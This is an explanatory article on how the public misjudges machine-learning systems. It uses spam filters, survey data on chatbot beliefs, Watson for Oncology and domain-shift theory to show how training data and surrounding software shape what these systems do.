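# Public Misunderstanding of Machine Learning: Training Data, Surrounding Software and Regulation

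## What a machine-learning system is made of

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer learns part of a program's behaviour from examples, so nobody has to write out every rule. It is used in spam filters, the vision of self-driving cars, programs that look for tumours in scans, and chatbots such as ChatGPT. People outside the field, including lawmakers, often judge these systems by how intelligent they seem. But what a system does in use also depends heavily on the data it learned from and the ordinary software that people wrote around the learned part, both of which are harder to see. How heavily is disputed, and the answer has been changing quickly. Some limits that looked permanent a few years ago no longer hold for language models, so dismissing every bold claim about AI can be as mistaken as believing them all.

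The vocabulary for that dispute is easiest to learn from the email spam filter, a mundane system that almost everybody uses.

### One message, start to finish

Apache SpamAssassin is a good example because it is open source and its developers document its parts. When a message arrives, the mail server passes it to the filter, which runs a long series of tests on the sender's details and the text. Programmers wrote most of these tests by hand. For example, a test may look for the word "Viagra" or check whether the sending server is on a public blocklist. A few tests instead use numbers that the program has derived from mail somebody had already sorted into spam and good mail. Every test that applies adds its points to a total, according to SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, and if the total reaches a threshold (5.0 unless an administrator changes it), the filter labels the message as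 spam.

Labelling is all it does. A separate program has to examine the score and put the message in a folder.

The derived numbers and the formula that applies them to a new message make up the *model*, the learned part of the system. The rest, which people wrote, is the *surrounding software*: the feed that delivers the mail, the hand-written tests, the threshold, and the program that moves messages into folders. The *system* is the model and the surrounding software together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, defining an AI system as one or more models plus other components.

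A person chooses the threshold, a single number that determines which messages go to the spam folder. In an old test run that appears in SpamAssassin's *FP%/FN% Percentages*, the filter with a threshold of 5.0 wrongly flagged 9 of 29,452 good messages and missed 688 of 27,908 spam messages. The imbalance is deliberate, because the team considers losing a good message to the spam folder much more dangerous than letting a spam message through, as one of the developers explained on the weblog jmason.ie (2008). Even so, the project considers 5.0 suitable for a single user and advises internet providers to use something like 8.0 or 10.0. Changing the threshold changes which messages land in the spam folder without changing the model.

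Gmail's filter is far larger and mostly secret, but the visible parts are similar. According to Google's *Add custom spam filters to Gmail*, an organisation's administrator can keep a list of approved senders, whose mail skips the spam filter and reaches the inbox unless it carries a virus or belongs to a larger attack. The administrator can also send suspect mail to a quarantine for somebody to review. The button for reporting spam is ordinary software too, but Kumaran (2022), writing as a Gmail product manager, explains in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* that the filters learn from what users mark, so a click on the button can become training data.

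The surrounding software can also fail on its own. On 24 January 2026, Gmail's spam checks failed at high rates for almost five hours, and users saw banners warning that Gmail had not scanned their messages. According to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026), one backend component had a temporary error, other software kept retrying, and the retries overloaded the spam-checking services. Engineers added capacity and changed the retry rules. Google's account does not attribute the failure to the model, and a better model would not have prevented it.

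### Training, and how to tell whether it worked

SpamAssassin's learned component is one of the simplest kinds of model. Its database lists words and other fragments with the number of times each has appeared in spam and in good mail. *Training* means running sorted messages through the program to update these counts. If "refinance" has appeared in 400 of 1,000 spam messages and 4 of 1,000 good ones, and spam and good mail arrive in equal numbers, the odds that a new message containing the word is spam are 100 to 1. A second word that is five times as common in good mail as in spam lowers the odds to 20 to 1. The simplest version of the method multiplies the odds this way for each telling word, treating the words as independent, and converts the result into a probability. The link between "refinance" and spam comes from the counts, not from a rule a programmer wrote. Larger models, including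 neural networks, have millions or billions of numbers called weights instead of counts, and the training procedure adjusts them when the output is wrong.

The sorted messages are the *training data*. The manual for SpamAssassin's *sa-learn* tool recommends at least 1,000 messages of each kind, and reports that in the developers' tests, going beyond about 5,000 brought no significant gain. It urges administrators to hand-sort mail from their own server and avoid public samples, which may skew the results. The *distribution*, meaning how often each kind of case occurs in a body of data or in use, can differ from one server to another. A mortgage broker gets plenty of legitimate mail about refinancing and a school does not, so the counts from one are a poor guide to mail at the other.

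A spam filter trained on old spam and new good mail will treat an old date stamp as a sign of spam. That pattern holds in the training data but is useless for sorting incoming mail. Training data also become outdated as the mail changes, which is one form of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases in the training data and the cases that come up in use.

The goal of training is *generalisation*, meaning good performance on cases that were not in the training data. To measure it, developers hold some data back as a *test set*. For example, *AURA* (2026) built a detector for email threats using eight collections of messages. It split each collection into 70% for training, 10% for validation (comparing settings during development) and 20% for the final test, keeping that collection's ratio of spam to legitimate mail the same in every part. The test therefore measures how well the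 detector handles new messages from the same eight sources, and is much weaker evidence of how it would handle an inbox unlike any of them. One of the eight is a set of 100,000 computer-generated emails, exactly half of them spam, which doesn't represent any real inbox.

A harder test uses messages from a different source. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested a text-message filter built on BERT, a small language model, on 913 spam messages from a separate, newer collection. The filter caught 910. This is real evidence that it generalises, though most of the newer messages resembled the older ones. The researchers counted only 61 as new in meaning, and the filter did well on those too. Because the newer collection contains only spam, the test can't show how often the filter wrongly flags legitimate messages, and a filter that flagged every message would have caught all 913.

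A *benchmark* is a fixed test that many teams use to compare their systems. The organisers of CEAS, a 2008 spam-filtering contest, assembled 39,154 messages from live email, and those messages are still in the pool for *AURA* eighteen years later. Benchmarks become outdated, and a score means little if the test items have leaked into the training data, which Bengio and colleagues call data contamination.

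Any system that raises alarms should also be judged by its *positive predictive value*, the share of its alarms that are right. In the old SpamAssassin test, the filter raised 27,229 alarms and 9 were wrong, which gives 99.97%. But nearly half the messages in that test were spam. Suppose the same model, with the same threshold and error rates, filtered an account where one message in a thousand is spam. Out of a million messages, it would catch about 975 of the 1,000 spam messages and wrongly flag about 305 good ones, so almost a quarter of its alarms would be false.

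### The small black box

Engineers who run machine-learning systems have long complained that the learned part gets all the attention. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), written by a group at Google, is the classic statement of this complaint. Technical debt is programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but require more maintenance later, and the paper argues that machine learning builds up such debt where it is hard to notice. Its best-known figure shows the learning code as a small black box among much larger boxes for the surrounding infrastructure. The paper suggests that a mature system might end up with at most 5% learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which carries data into and out of general-purpose packages.

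The 5% is a rough illustration from people with long experience, who report no count of any actual system. Lines of code are also a poor guide to importance, since a short training program can produce the system's most important component. The picture is more reliable as a guide to where things go wrong, and two of the mechanisms in the paper explain why.

Sculley and colleagues use the term "entanglement" for the way a model mixes many inputs together, so that a change in one alters the importance of the rest. They summarize it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a spam filter adds 2 points if the sender is missing from the recipient's address book and 2 points if the message links to an unfamiliar site, with a threshold of 3. A message from a friend in the address book that contains an unfamiliar link scores 2 and gets through. Then the address-book feed breaks, and the team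 retrains the model without it. Because the two signals nearly always occurred together in the training mail, the training procedure gives all 4 points to the link. The friend's next message with an unfamiliar link scores 4 and goes to spam. The fault shows up in the link test, which nobody edited. Sculley and colleagues add that people often set thresholds by hand, so a threshold that suited the old model may be wrong for the retrained one.

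The other mechanism is undeclared dependence on data. Suppose the filter writes its scores to a log, and another team starts using them to rank newsletters. Sculley and colleagues call that team's program an undeclared consumer. When the filter's owners improve their model, the newsletter ranking changes and neither team knows why. The filter's own inputs can cause the same problem, which the paper calls an unstable data dependency. For example, the filter may use sender reputation scores from another team's system. If those scores have always been too high, the model will have adjusted to the error, and the filter will get worse when someone corrects it without warning. Compilers and similar tools can trace which pieces of code rely on others, but tools that did this for data were far less common in 2015. The available remedies also had drawbacks. Using a frozen copy of the reputation scores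 prevents unexpected changes, but the copy gradually goes out of date.

All this comes from engineers' experience with models that score and rank things, before large language models existed.

### From predicting text to acting

A *large language model* is a model that developers train on very large amounts of text. In the first stage of training, the model receives a passage and predicts what comes next, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the true continuation slightly more likely. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, and the model learns a great deal about the subjects the text covers. Nobody has to sort these examples by hand, as people do with spam, because the text already contains the right answer.

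Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a grade, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to high grades. Sometimes the grades reflect human preferences. No person needs to be involved when a program can check the result, such as whether a sum is right or a piece of code passes its tests. These graded tasks are also training data, although they are very different from a folder of old mail.

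The trained model only turns text into more text. To make a chatbot, developers add surrounding software. Bengio and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's products at the time they wrote, when GPT-5 was a model and ChatGPT was a system that combined several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

An *agent* has to complete a task over many steps, so it needs more than a chat window. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a pair, agent = ⟨model, harness⟩. The *harness*, also called a scaffold, is the surrounding software that lets a language model act. Suppose a user wants an agent to settle a disputed invoice. The harness selects relevant emails that fit within the limited amount of text the model can process at once and shows them to the model. The model outputs a proposed step,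 such as a search of the mailbox or a draft reply. The harness carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next step. This loop distinguishes an agent from a model that answers once and stops. The harness also keeps a record of progress, checks results and blocks steps that the user has not permitted. The paper sorts the harness's work into six responsibilities: observation, context, control, action, state, and verification or governance. Researchers can measure how much a good harness adds by testing the same model with different harnesses.

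### What counts as hype

The word "agent" also has an ordinary meaning, which suggests somebody with intentions. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that much of the field's vocabulary has both a narrow technical sense and a rich everyday one, and that companies and researchers can benefit from the everyday sense and retreat to the technical one when challenged. "Reasoning", for example, technically means that a model generates intermediate text before its final answer. They treat human-like descriptions of this kind as a form of hype, insofar as they misrepresent, distort or exaggerate what the systems can do. Their argument is philosophical and based on examples, and they do not measure whether readers are misled. An inflated name also does not show that a capability is weak, since models that generate intermediate text do markedly better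 at mathematics and programming.

For weighing evidence, it is more useful to define *hype* plainly, as public claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence for them. A startling claim with good evidence is not hype, however excited the person making it sounds. The date matters too, since a claim that was hype in 2023 may be fact at the end of 2026.

The rules that governments should write for machine-learning systems depend on what people outside the field and their lawmakers believe about the systems, and whether their mistakes lean mostly one way. The rules also depend on how tightly training data and surrounding software limit what the systems can do now, and whether the answer is the same for a spam filter as for an agent.

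## What the public believes about AI systems, and where the errors come from

In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of US adults from February of that year, about three in ten named chatbots as the technology that first comes to mind when they think of AI, and only 3% named search engines. YouGov (2026), a polling company, found in April that 34% of Americans could identify what the abbreviation LLM (large language model) stands for, as could only 41% of daily AI users. Knowing the term matters less than what people think happens between typing a question and reading the answer, because those beliefs can affect which answers they trust.

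### What happens when you ask a chatbot a question

The most detailed evidence comes from an August 2025 survey of 2,301 US adults by the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research. They weighted the sample to represent the country and reported a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. They also released the full dataset, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026), by the education researcher Punya Mishra, breaks the answers down by group.

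Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text. When asked how chatbots learn to write, 39% chose the best answer, that they read huge amounts of text. A third thought programmers had written down rules for writing, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

The pollsters also asked what the system does when it responds. Only 28% chose the intended answer, that it uses learned patterns to guess which words should come next. Another 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a human in the background writes each reply. With four options, random guessing would give about 25%, so 28% is a poor result. The database answer was chosen far more often than chance would predict, which suggests that many respondents had a definite picture of the system as a search engine.

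Using chatbots did not correct the belief that their answers come from a database. Frequent users knew more about how the systems learn, but only 27% of regular users knew how the answers arise, and 44% chose the database. Users were also no better at recognizing what "hallucination" means. Only 51% of the sample knew that the system makes things up, while 21% thought it creates images in its mind and 18% thought too many questions have overwhelmed it. Non-users got this right slightly more often than users, by 52% to 49%. Mishra finds that surprising, but chance could produce a three-point gap in a sample of this size.

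These results depend on an answer key that is open to question. Its correct answer, "guessing what words should come next", describes a model on its own, but in many chatbots the surrounding software can also search the web and pass the results to the model before it replies. Someone who chose "looking up" in August 2025 may well have seen ChatGPT do this. That option is still wrong about "the exact answer", because the model composes the reply and can misstate the retrieved page. The other wrong answers are also partly true, since many older customer-service bots follow scripts, and developers pay people to write example answers for the later stages of training.

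The official answer is close to a misconception described in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026). The psychologist Zhicheng Lin accepts that models work by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) but objects to treating this as a full account of what the systems are. One of his examples is GeneGPT, a model connected to US government databases of genetic information, which scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. GeneGPT was still predicting tokens, but some of those tokens formed database queries.

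So a person who picked the database was wrong about the model but partly right about the product. The error still does harm when the product is not searching. In the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented, and one of them told the judge in 2023 that he had thought ChatGPT was a kind of super search engine. Mishra suspects that the database belief leads many people to trust chatbots too much. That is plausible, but the analysis does not compare how much people with and without this belief trust the answers.

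### Judging a model by a few answers

People can also learn about a chatbot by trying it, without any theory of how it works. Nobody can try every question, so when people see a model get one question right or wrong, they adjust what they expect of it on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how well this works in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They call this extrapolation the *human generalisation function* and write it *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), the probability a person assigns to model *f* answering question *x* correctly after seeing its response to another question, *x*′.

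The reason to measure it is that people decide what to use a model for. A benchmark fixes the questions in advance, so a model that gets everything right that its rival does, and more besides, can't score lower. In use, the score is

Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)),

where *h* is the share of use that goes to question *x*, and *t* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Since *h* depends on what people believe about the model, a better model can end up with a lower score.

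Their illustration uses mathematics. Model A can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user who tries A soon sees its limits and sends it only arithmetic, so every answer is right. The same user sees B solve a multivariable problem, concludes that it can do any mathematics, and sends it equal amounts of all three. Now a third of the answers are wrong, although B can do everything A can. (B has also solved more problems, so which one served the user better depends on what a wrong answer costs.)

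To find out how people extrapolate, the researchers recruited participants online, showed each one a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. The participant then saw how a model had responded to a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers did not tell participants which model it was. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, one covering academic and professional subjects and the other containing tasks that were hard for language models. In a pilot, most random pairs of questions did not lead participants to revise their estimates, so the researchers trained BERT, the small language model from the text-message filter, to find pairs that would, and used more of those. They collected 18,972 judgements in all.

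People generalised in fairly predictable ways. They were more likely to revise a belief after a wrong answer (46%, by BERT's estimate) than after a right one (32%). For instance, a right answer to a basic question about colours would probably not change what somebody expected on a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer might.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight large language models on how well people's expectations matched each model's results, using BERT's predictions in place of fresh human judgements. When right and wrong answers counted equally, which suits a user who relies on a model whenever confidence passes 50%, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When wrong answers counted so heavily that the user needed 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392. The researchers conclude that where mistakes have serious consequences,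 more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose for them.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The gap between first and last is 0.013, from 500 sampled pairs of questions. At the 99% setting, the formula reduces almost entirely to people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. People were a little over 60% confident on those questions for both the best and the worst model, and the formula gives GPT-4 almost no credit for getting fewer questions wrong. Nobody in the study used a model for real work, either. The better-supported result is that people carried their confidence over to questions where the models failed, whichever model it was.

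The particular failures are out of date. In one, Llama-2, an open model from 2023, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then got a line of simple arithmetic wrong. The best models can now do such arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues expected the way people generalise to change too, and recommended collecting new judgements over time.

Other work suggests that the habit has a deeper cause than unfamiliarity. In *Human Learning about AI Performance*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that people use the same mental model for machines that they use for other people. They treat ability as a single hidden quantity that governs every task in a field, and they assume that what is hard for people is hard for the machine. This works well for judging people, since someone who can do calculus can nearly always add. Dreyfuss and Raux paid participants for accurate predictions of AI performance and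 found that they relied strongly on how hard each task seemed for a person. In an interview for Zaino's *New Research Highlights the Psychology and Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Raux says that people overreact to "both hard successes and easy mistakes". The two economists also ran a field test with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Among equally unhelpful answers, those less similar to what a human adviser might have said reduced trust in the chatbot more.

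### Too much credit, too little, and the wrong mechanism

People can overestimate an AI system's ability, underestimate it, or misunderstand how the system works. Surveys often fail to distinguish these errors, though they have different consequences.

The strongest evidence that people give AI too much credit comes from cases where they act on bad advice. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment from this year in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident. People also expect too much help with simple tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared what people said they would use AI for with what they did. Almost nobody said they would use it to find another word for "enjoy" or to work out what day comes two days after Monday, but 54% used it for the first task and more than 21% for the second. Using AI for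 such tasks seems unlikely to save time. The result also shows that polls about AI use can be badly wrong when they rely on people's own accounts.

Psychologists have a longer record of people giving algorithms too little credit. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that people lose confidence in a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they have also seen it beat a human forecaster. In 2019 Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that consumers discount an algorithm's advice on tasks that seem subjective, even in areas where algorithms often do better than people. Those experiments predate today's chatbots, but doctors may have made a similar mistake with GPT-4. Lin describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that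 chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. The doctors may have dismissed good suggestions or asked poor questions, and the scores don't show which. In a follow-up with the same cases, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then combined the two assessments. Clinicians working this way scored 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources.

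Forecasts also suggest that the public expects too little of AI. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave median dates for when AI will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The public said 2037, the experts said 2030, and the superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, said 2028. By the end of 2026 the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. They may not yet succeed 80% of the time, but 2037 already looks late. The public group leans towards people who enjoy taking part in research, so the wider public's forecasts may be even less accurate.

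Expert opinion is also an unsettled standard for judging public beliefs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that experts disagreed substantially with one another, and that almost all the forecasts were far more cautious than those of the heads of AI companies, who were warning that superintelligence was close. A member of the public who disagrees with the median expert is therefore not necessarily wrong, and only later events can show who was closer.

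Lin's taxonomy covers six misconceptions about how the systems work. Most are slogans, and each has some truth in it.

| What people say | What is true in it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| It's just autocomplete, or a "stochastic parrot" | The first stage of training consists of predicting the next token | Later training and tools change what the system can do |
| It's the average of the internet | Training on text favours common patterns | Bland answers mostly reflect settings and product choices |
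| It only memorises its training data | Models do reproduce some passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during use | The product may store chats separately and feed them back in |
| Fine-tuning is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the skills |
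| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | A mind and the ability to do a task are different things |

Lin's article argues from examples and does not count how many people hold each belief. Experts coined several of these slogans for limited purposes. "Stochastic parrots" came from a broad critique of how companies build very large models, and it became a misconception when people began to use it to describe everything a chatbot can do. Scientific publishers now write such ideas into their rules. The Association for Psychological Science warns authors that language models can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin objects that this depends on the system, since one that retrieves papers and checks its claims against them differs in this respect from a model used alone.

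Educated critics make the same mistake. In June 2026 the cardiologist Alan Fraser published *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a polemic against describing software in human terms. Fraser writes that computers can outdo people at feats of memory if someone has programmed them with access to all the relevant answers, and that they can write code, "but only if they have been programmed to do that too". Read literally, these claims are close to the database and programmers'-rules answers from the Searchlight survey.

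A wrong idea of how an AI system works can lead people to trust it too much or too little. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up stored answers will tend to trust it on a point of law, where it may be inventing a case, and to doubt it on a new problem, since nobody could have stored the answer. Correcting that belief could lower the person's trust in the first case and raise it in the second.

### Where the errors come from

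People worried about inflated expectations of computers before electronic ones existed. Fraser quotes Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1842 against "exaggerated ideas" of the powers of Charles Babbage's proposed mechanical computer. Since then, the errors have come partly from users and partly from the people who name, sell and report on the machines.

The classic case on the users' side is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by scanning a typed sentence for keywords and rephrasing it with a template, so "I am unhappy about my job" might become "How long have you been unhappy about your job?" Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. People now call this the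 *ELIZA effect*, the tendency to read understanding into a program because its replies sound right. ELIZA had no learned part and followed a script, so the 21% in the Searchlight survey would have been right about it.

The conditions for the ELIZA effect are much stronger today. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) found that 52% of American adults used language models, and that 65% of those users had held spoken back-and-forth conversations with one. The comparison with ELIZA is limited, though, because ELIZA's fluency was no evidence of ability, while a current model that explains a tax rule fluently often has the rule right. Even so, users can't tell from fluency alone whether a particular answer is right, or whether the system is aware of them.

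Researchers have long added to the problem with the names they give their programs. In a 1976 essay titled "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics". A programmer names a procedure UNDERSTAND and soon believes that it understands. McDermott proposed giving the procedure a meaningless label such as G0034 and seeing whether anyone, including the programmer, still found it impressive. According to LaCroix and colleagues, John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955 as a provocative label that would attract attention and money for a summer workshop. LaCroix and colleagues object that the more recent term "hallucination" suggests a mind that perceives things, and one in five people in the Searchlight survey did take it that way.

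The press has sometimes added to public misunderstanding of AI, often by faithfully reporting what officials said. In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, an early learning machine by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, whose work it was funding. In the demonstration, a large IBM computer learned within about fifty attempts to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. That was hype. A single-layer perceptron can't learn even some very simple patterns, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in a 1969 book. The same article predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and translate speech instantly. The card-sorting demonstration didn't support any of these predictions, but more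 than half a century later, distant descendants of the perceptron do recognise people, name them and translate speech.

There is less evidence than critics tend to assume that marketing and journalism mislead people by describing AI in human terms. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such wording on 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Participants read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation of language models or recommendation systems, in a human-like or a plain version. The human-like version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind the models. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society. When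 the researchers pooled the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on twelve of thirteen measures and was inconclusive on the last. A separate group that read articles about catastrophic risks from AI became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and about safety testing, so the method could detect a shift.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed three groups short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, while a fourth group watched nothing. The 470 participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, and the result held in a second study with 604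 people nine months later. The machine video did not change beliefs about language models' mental capacities, but in the second study it made people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves.

The two findings are compatible. Hou and colleagues changed the phrasing but kept the content the same, while Chen and colleagues changed the message. Only Chen and colleagues also asked about mental capacities. Telling people that a chatbot can be a companion affects what they believe about it, while a stray "thinks" in an article probably has much less effect, at least in one sitting. Hou and colleagues point out that the effects of such wording might add up over years, which a single session can't test. Chatbots also use human-like language themselves. Fraser asked several of them why they write in the first person, and ChatGPT replied that it makes them seem approachable. Fraser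 calls this sort of design deception. A chatbot's account of its maker's motives is weak evidence, but the effect that Chen and colleagues measured would have some commercial value to a company that sells companion chatbots.

Researchers also overclaim. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) puts much of the responsibility for AI hype on the research community. In Thais's view, an experiment supports a claim only if the result holds up outside that experiment. Claims fail this test when developers evaluate a system on data that don't represent the people it will serve, or treat a score on a narrow benchmark as proof of a general skill. Funders expect quick returns, which rewards exaggeration. Thais's examples include the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on a famous image-recognition benchmark and used the score in its marketing, and Amazon, which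 misrepresented how the police could use its face-recognition software.

Another of Thais's examples is harder to judge. DeepMind's researchers wrote in 2017 that a program had mastered the board game Go "without human knowledge", and Thais objects that people who understood the game built it. That is true, but the program had also learned without any human games, which was the surprising part and a fair reason for the phrase. Some of Thais's own scepticism has not held up. Thais describes language models as "perhaps of limited practical utility", which was doubtful in 2024 and is untenable now. Thais also writes that safe self-driving cars are not coming soon, although Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco at the time.

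### Watson for Oncology

In 2011 IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. IBM presented it as a technology that would change medicine, and began working with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, on Watson for Oncology, a product that would recommend treatments. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the product listed treatment options, sorted from recommended to not recommended, with supporting research. Hospitals in several countries, including India and South Korea, bought it.

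The quiz encouraged the kind of generalisation that Dreyfuss and Raux describe. Watson had done something very hard for people, so it was easy to believe that it could do other hard things. IBM's advertising also encouraged a mistake about how Watson worked. It emphasised how much medical literature Watson could read, and a hospital manager could easily imagine that it had worked out the best treatments from a vast store of patients' results.

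In 2017 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz, reporters at the medical news site STAT, reported that the recommendations of IBM's Watson for Oncology rested on the judgement of the Sloan Kettering doctors who had trained it. Internal IBM documents they obtained in 2018 showed that most of the training cases were synthetic, meaning that doctors had made up the patients and recorded the treatment they would choose. Some cancers had only about a hundred cases, and even lung cancer had only several hundred. The documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one example, the system suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding to treat a lung-cancer patient who was already bleeding severely. Sloan Kettering said this came from a test, not from the care of a real patient.

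Invented cases can teach current practice more directly than old records, which show what doctors prescribed years ago and contain few patients with rare combinations of problems. But Watson could learn from them only what a small group of specialists at one wealthy American hospital preferred. Hospitals that compared Watson with their own doctors got very different results. At Manipal Hospitals in India, it agreed with the doctors in 93% of 638 breast-cancer cases, while a Korean hospital found agreement in only about half of its colon-cancer cases. Local guidelines and insurance rules probably explain some of that gap. Neither figure shows whether patients did better, because a recommendation can match the doctor's and still be wrong.

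IBM sold most of its health-data business to the investment firm Francisco Partners in 2022. A reasonable conclusion was that a few hundred invented patients are too few to learn cancer care from. Many people concluded more broadly that AI was no good at medicine. Two years later, GPT-4, which had learned from a vast body of text, scored well above unaided physicians in the diagnostic trial that Lin describes.

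## How training data limits systems that predict

Watson for Oncology learned from a few hundred cases, but more cases alone might not have been enough to fix it. Some prediction systems that learned from hundreds of thousands of real patients have also done badly in hospitals. Training makes a model good on average over the cases that its developers collected, and more data from elsewhere may not do much to make it good on average over a particular hospital's patients.

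### The error that training reduces and the error that matters

Suppose a model *h* takes a patient's record *x* and gives a prediction *h*(*x*), and *y* is the right answer. A loss function *L* puts a number on each mistake. Training looks for the *h* with the smallest average loss on the *n* cases in the training data:

(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*h*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

The hospital cares about a different average:

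E[*L*(*h*(*x*), *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *Dₜ*

Here *Dₜ* is the distribution of patients the hospital will treat, and E means the average over all of them. If the training cases are a random draw from *Dₜ*, the two averages get closer as *n* grows, unless the model is so flexible that it can memorise its examples. If the cases come from another distribution, *Dₛ*, a larger *n* only gives a better estimate of the average over *Dₛ*. For example, a million more messages from a mortgage broker's server would do little to improve a school's spam filter.

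Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out a ceiling on the damage. They consider yes-or-no predictions, and call the place that supplies the training data the source and the place of use the target. Let εₛ(*h*) be the share of source cases the model gets wrong, and εₜ(*h*) the share of target cases. Then, for every model in the family that the developers are choosing from,

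εₜ(*h*) ≤ εₛ(*h*) + ½*d*(*Dₛ*, *Dₜ*) + λ

In words, the error in the new place is at most the error in the old place, plus a penalty for how different the two populations look, plus λ, the combined error of the one model that does best on both places together. To get *d*, take any two models from the family and measure how often they disagree on source cases and how often on target cases. The largest gap between those two rates that any pair produces, doubled, is *d*. (The published theorem estimates *d* from samples, and adds a term for sampling error that shrinks as the samples grow.)

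Let *h*\* be the model with the lowest combined error in the old and new places. In the new place, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of *d*, they disagree there at most ½*d* more often than in the old place. In the old place, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most εₛ(*h*) + εₛ(*h*\*) of the time. Adding these terms shows that the error of *h* in the new place is at most εₛ(*h*) + ½*d* + λ, where λ is the sum of *h*\*'s errors in the two places.

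For example, if a model is wrong on 5% of cases at the hospital where it was trained, ½*d* is 8 points and λ is 4 points, it will be wrong on at most 17% of cases at the new hospital, and possibly far fewer. When the populations are very different, this upper limit can exceed 100%, which makes it useless.

A hospital can estimate the *d* in the bound without any diagnoses. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a second model to tell source records from target records. The worse it does, the more alike the two populations are for this purpose. Estimating λ is harder because the hospital needs correct diagnoses for its own patients.

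### What can change

The inputs can change while their relationship to the outcome stays the same. For example, one hospital may treat more cancer patients than another, but patients with the same record have the same risk at both, so P(*x*) differs and P(*y* | *x*) does not. The model then has to make predictions about kinds of patients that were rare in its training data, and more examples of them will help.

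The base rate P(*y*) can also change while P(*x* | *y*) stays the same, meaning that the condition becomes more or less common but the patients who have it look the same. This is easy to correct without retraining the model, using the same arithmetic as the spam filter's odds. If the odds of the disease in a new hospital are twice what they were in the old one, every patient's odds double.

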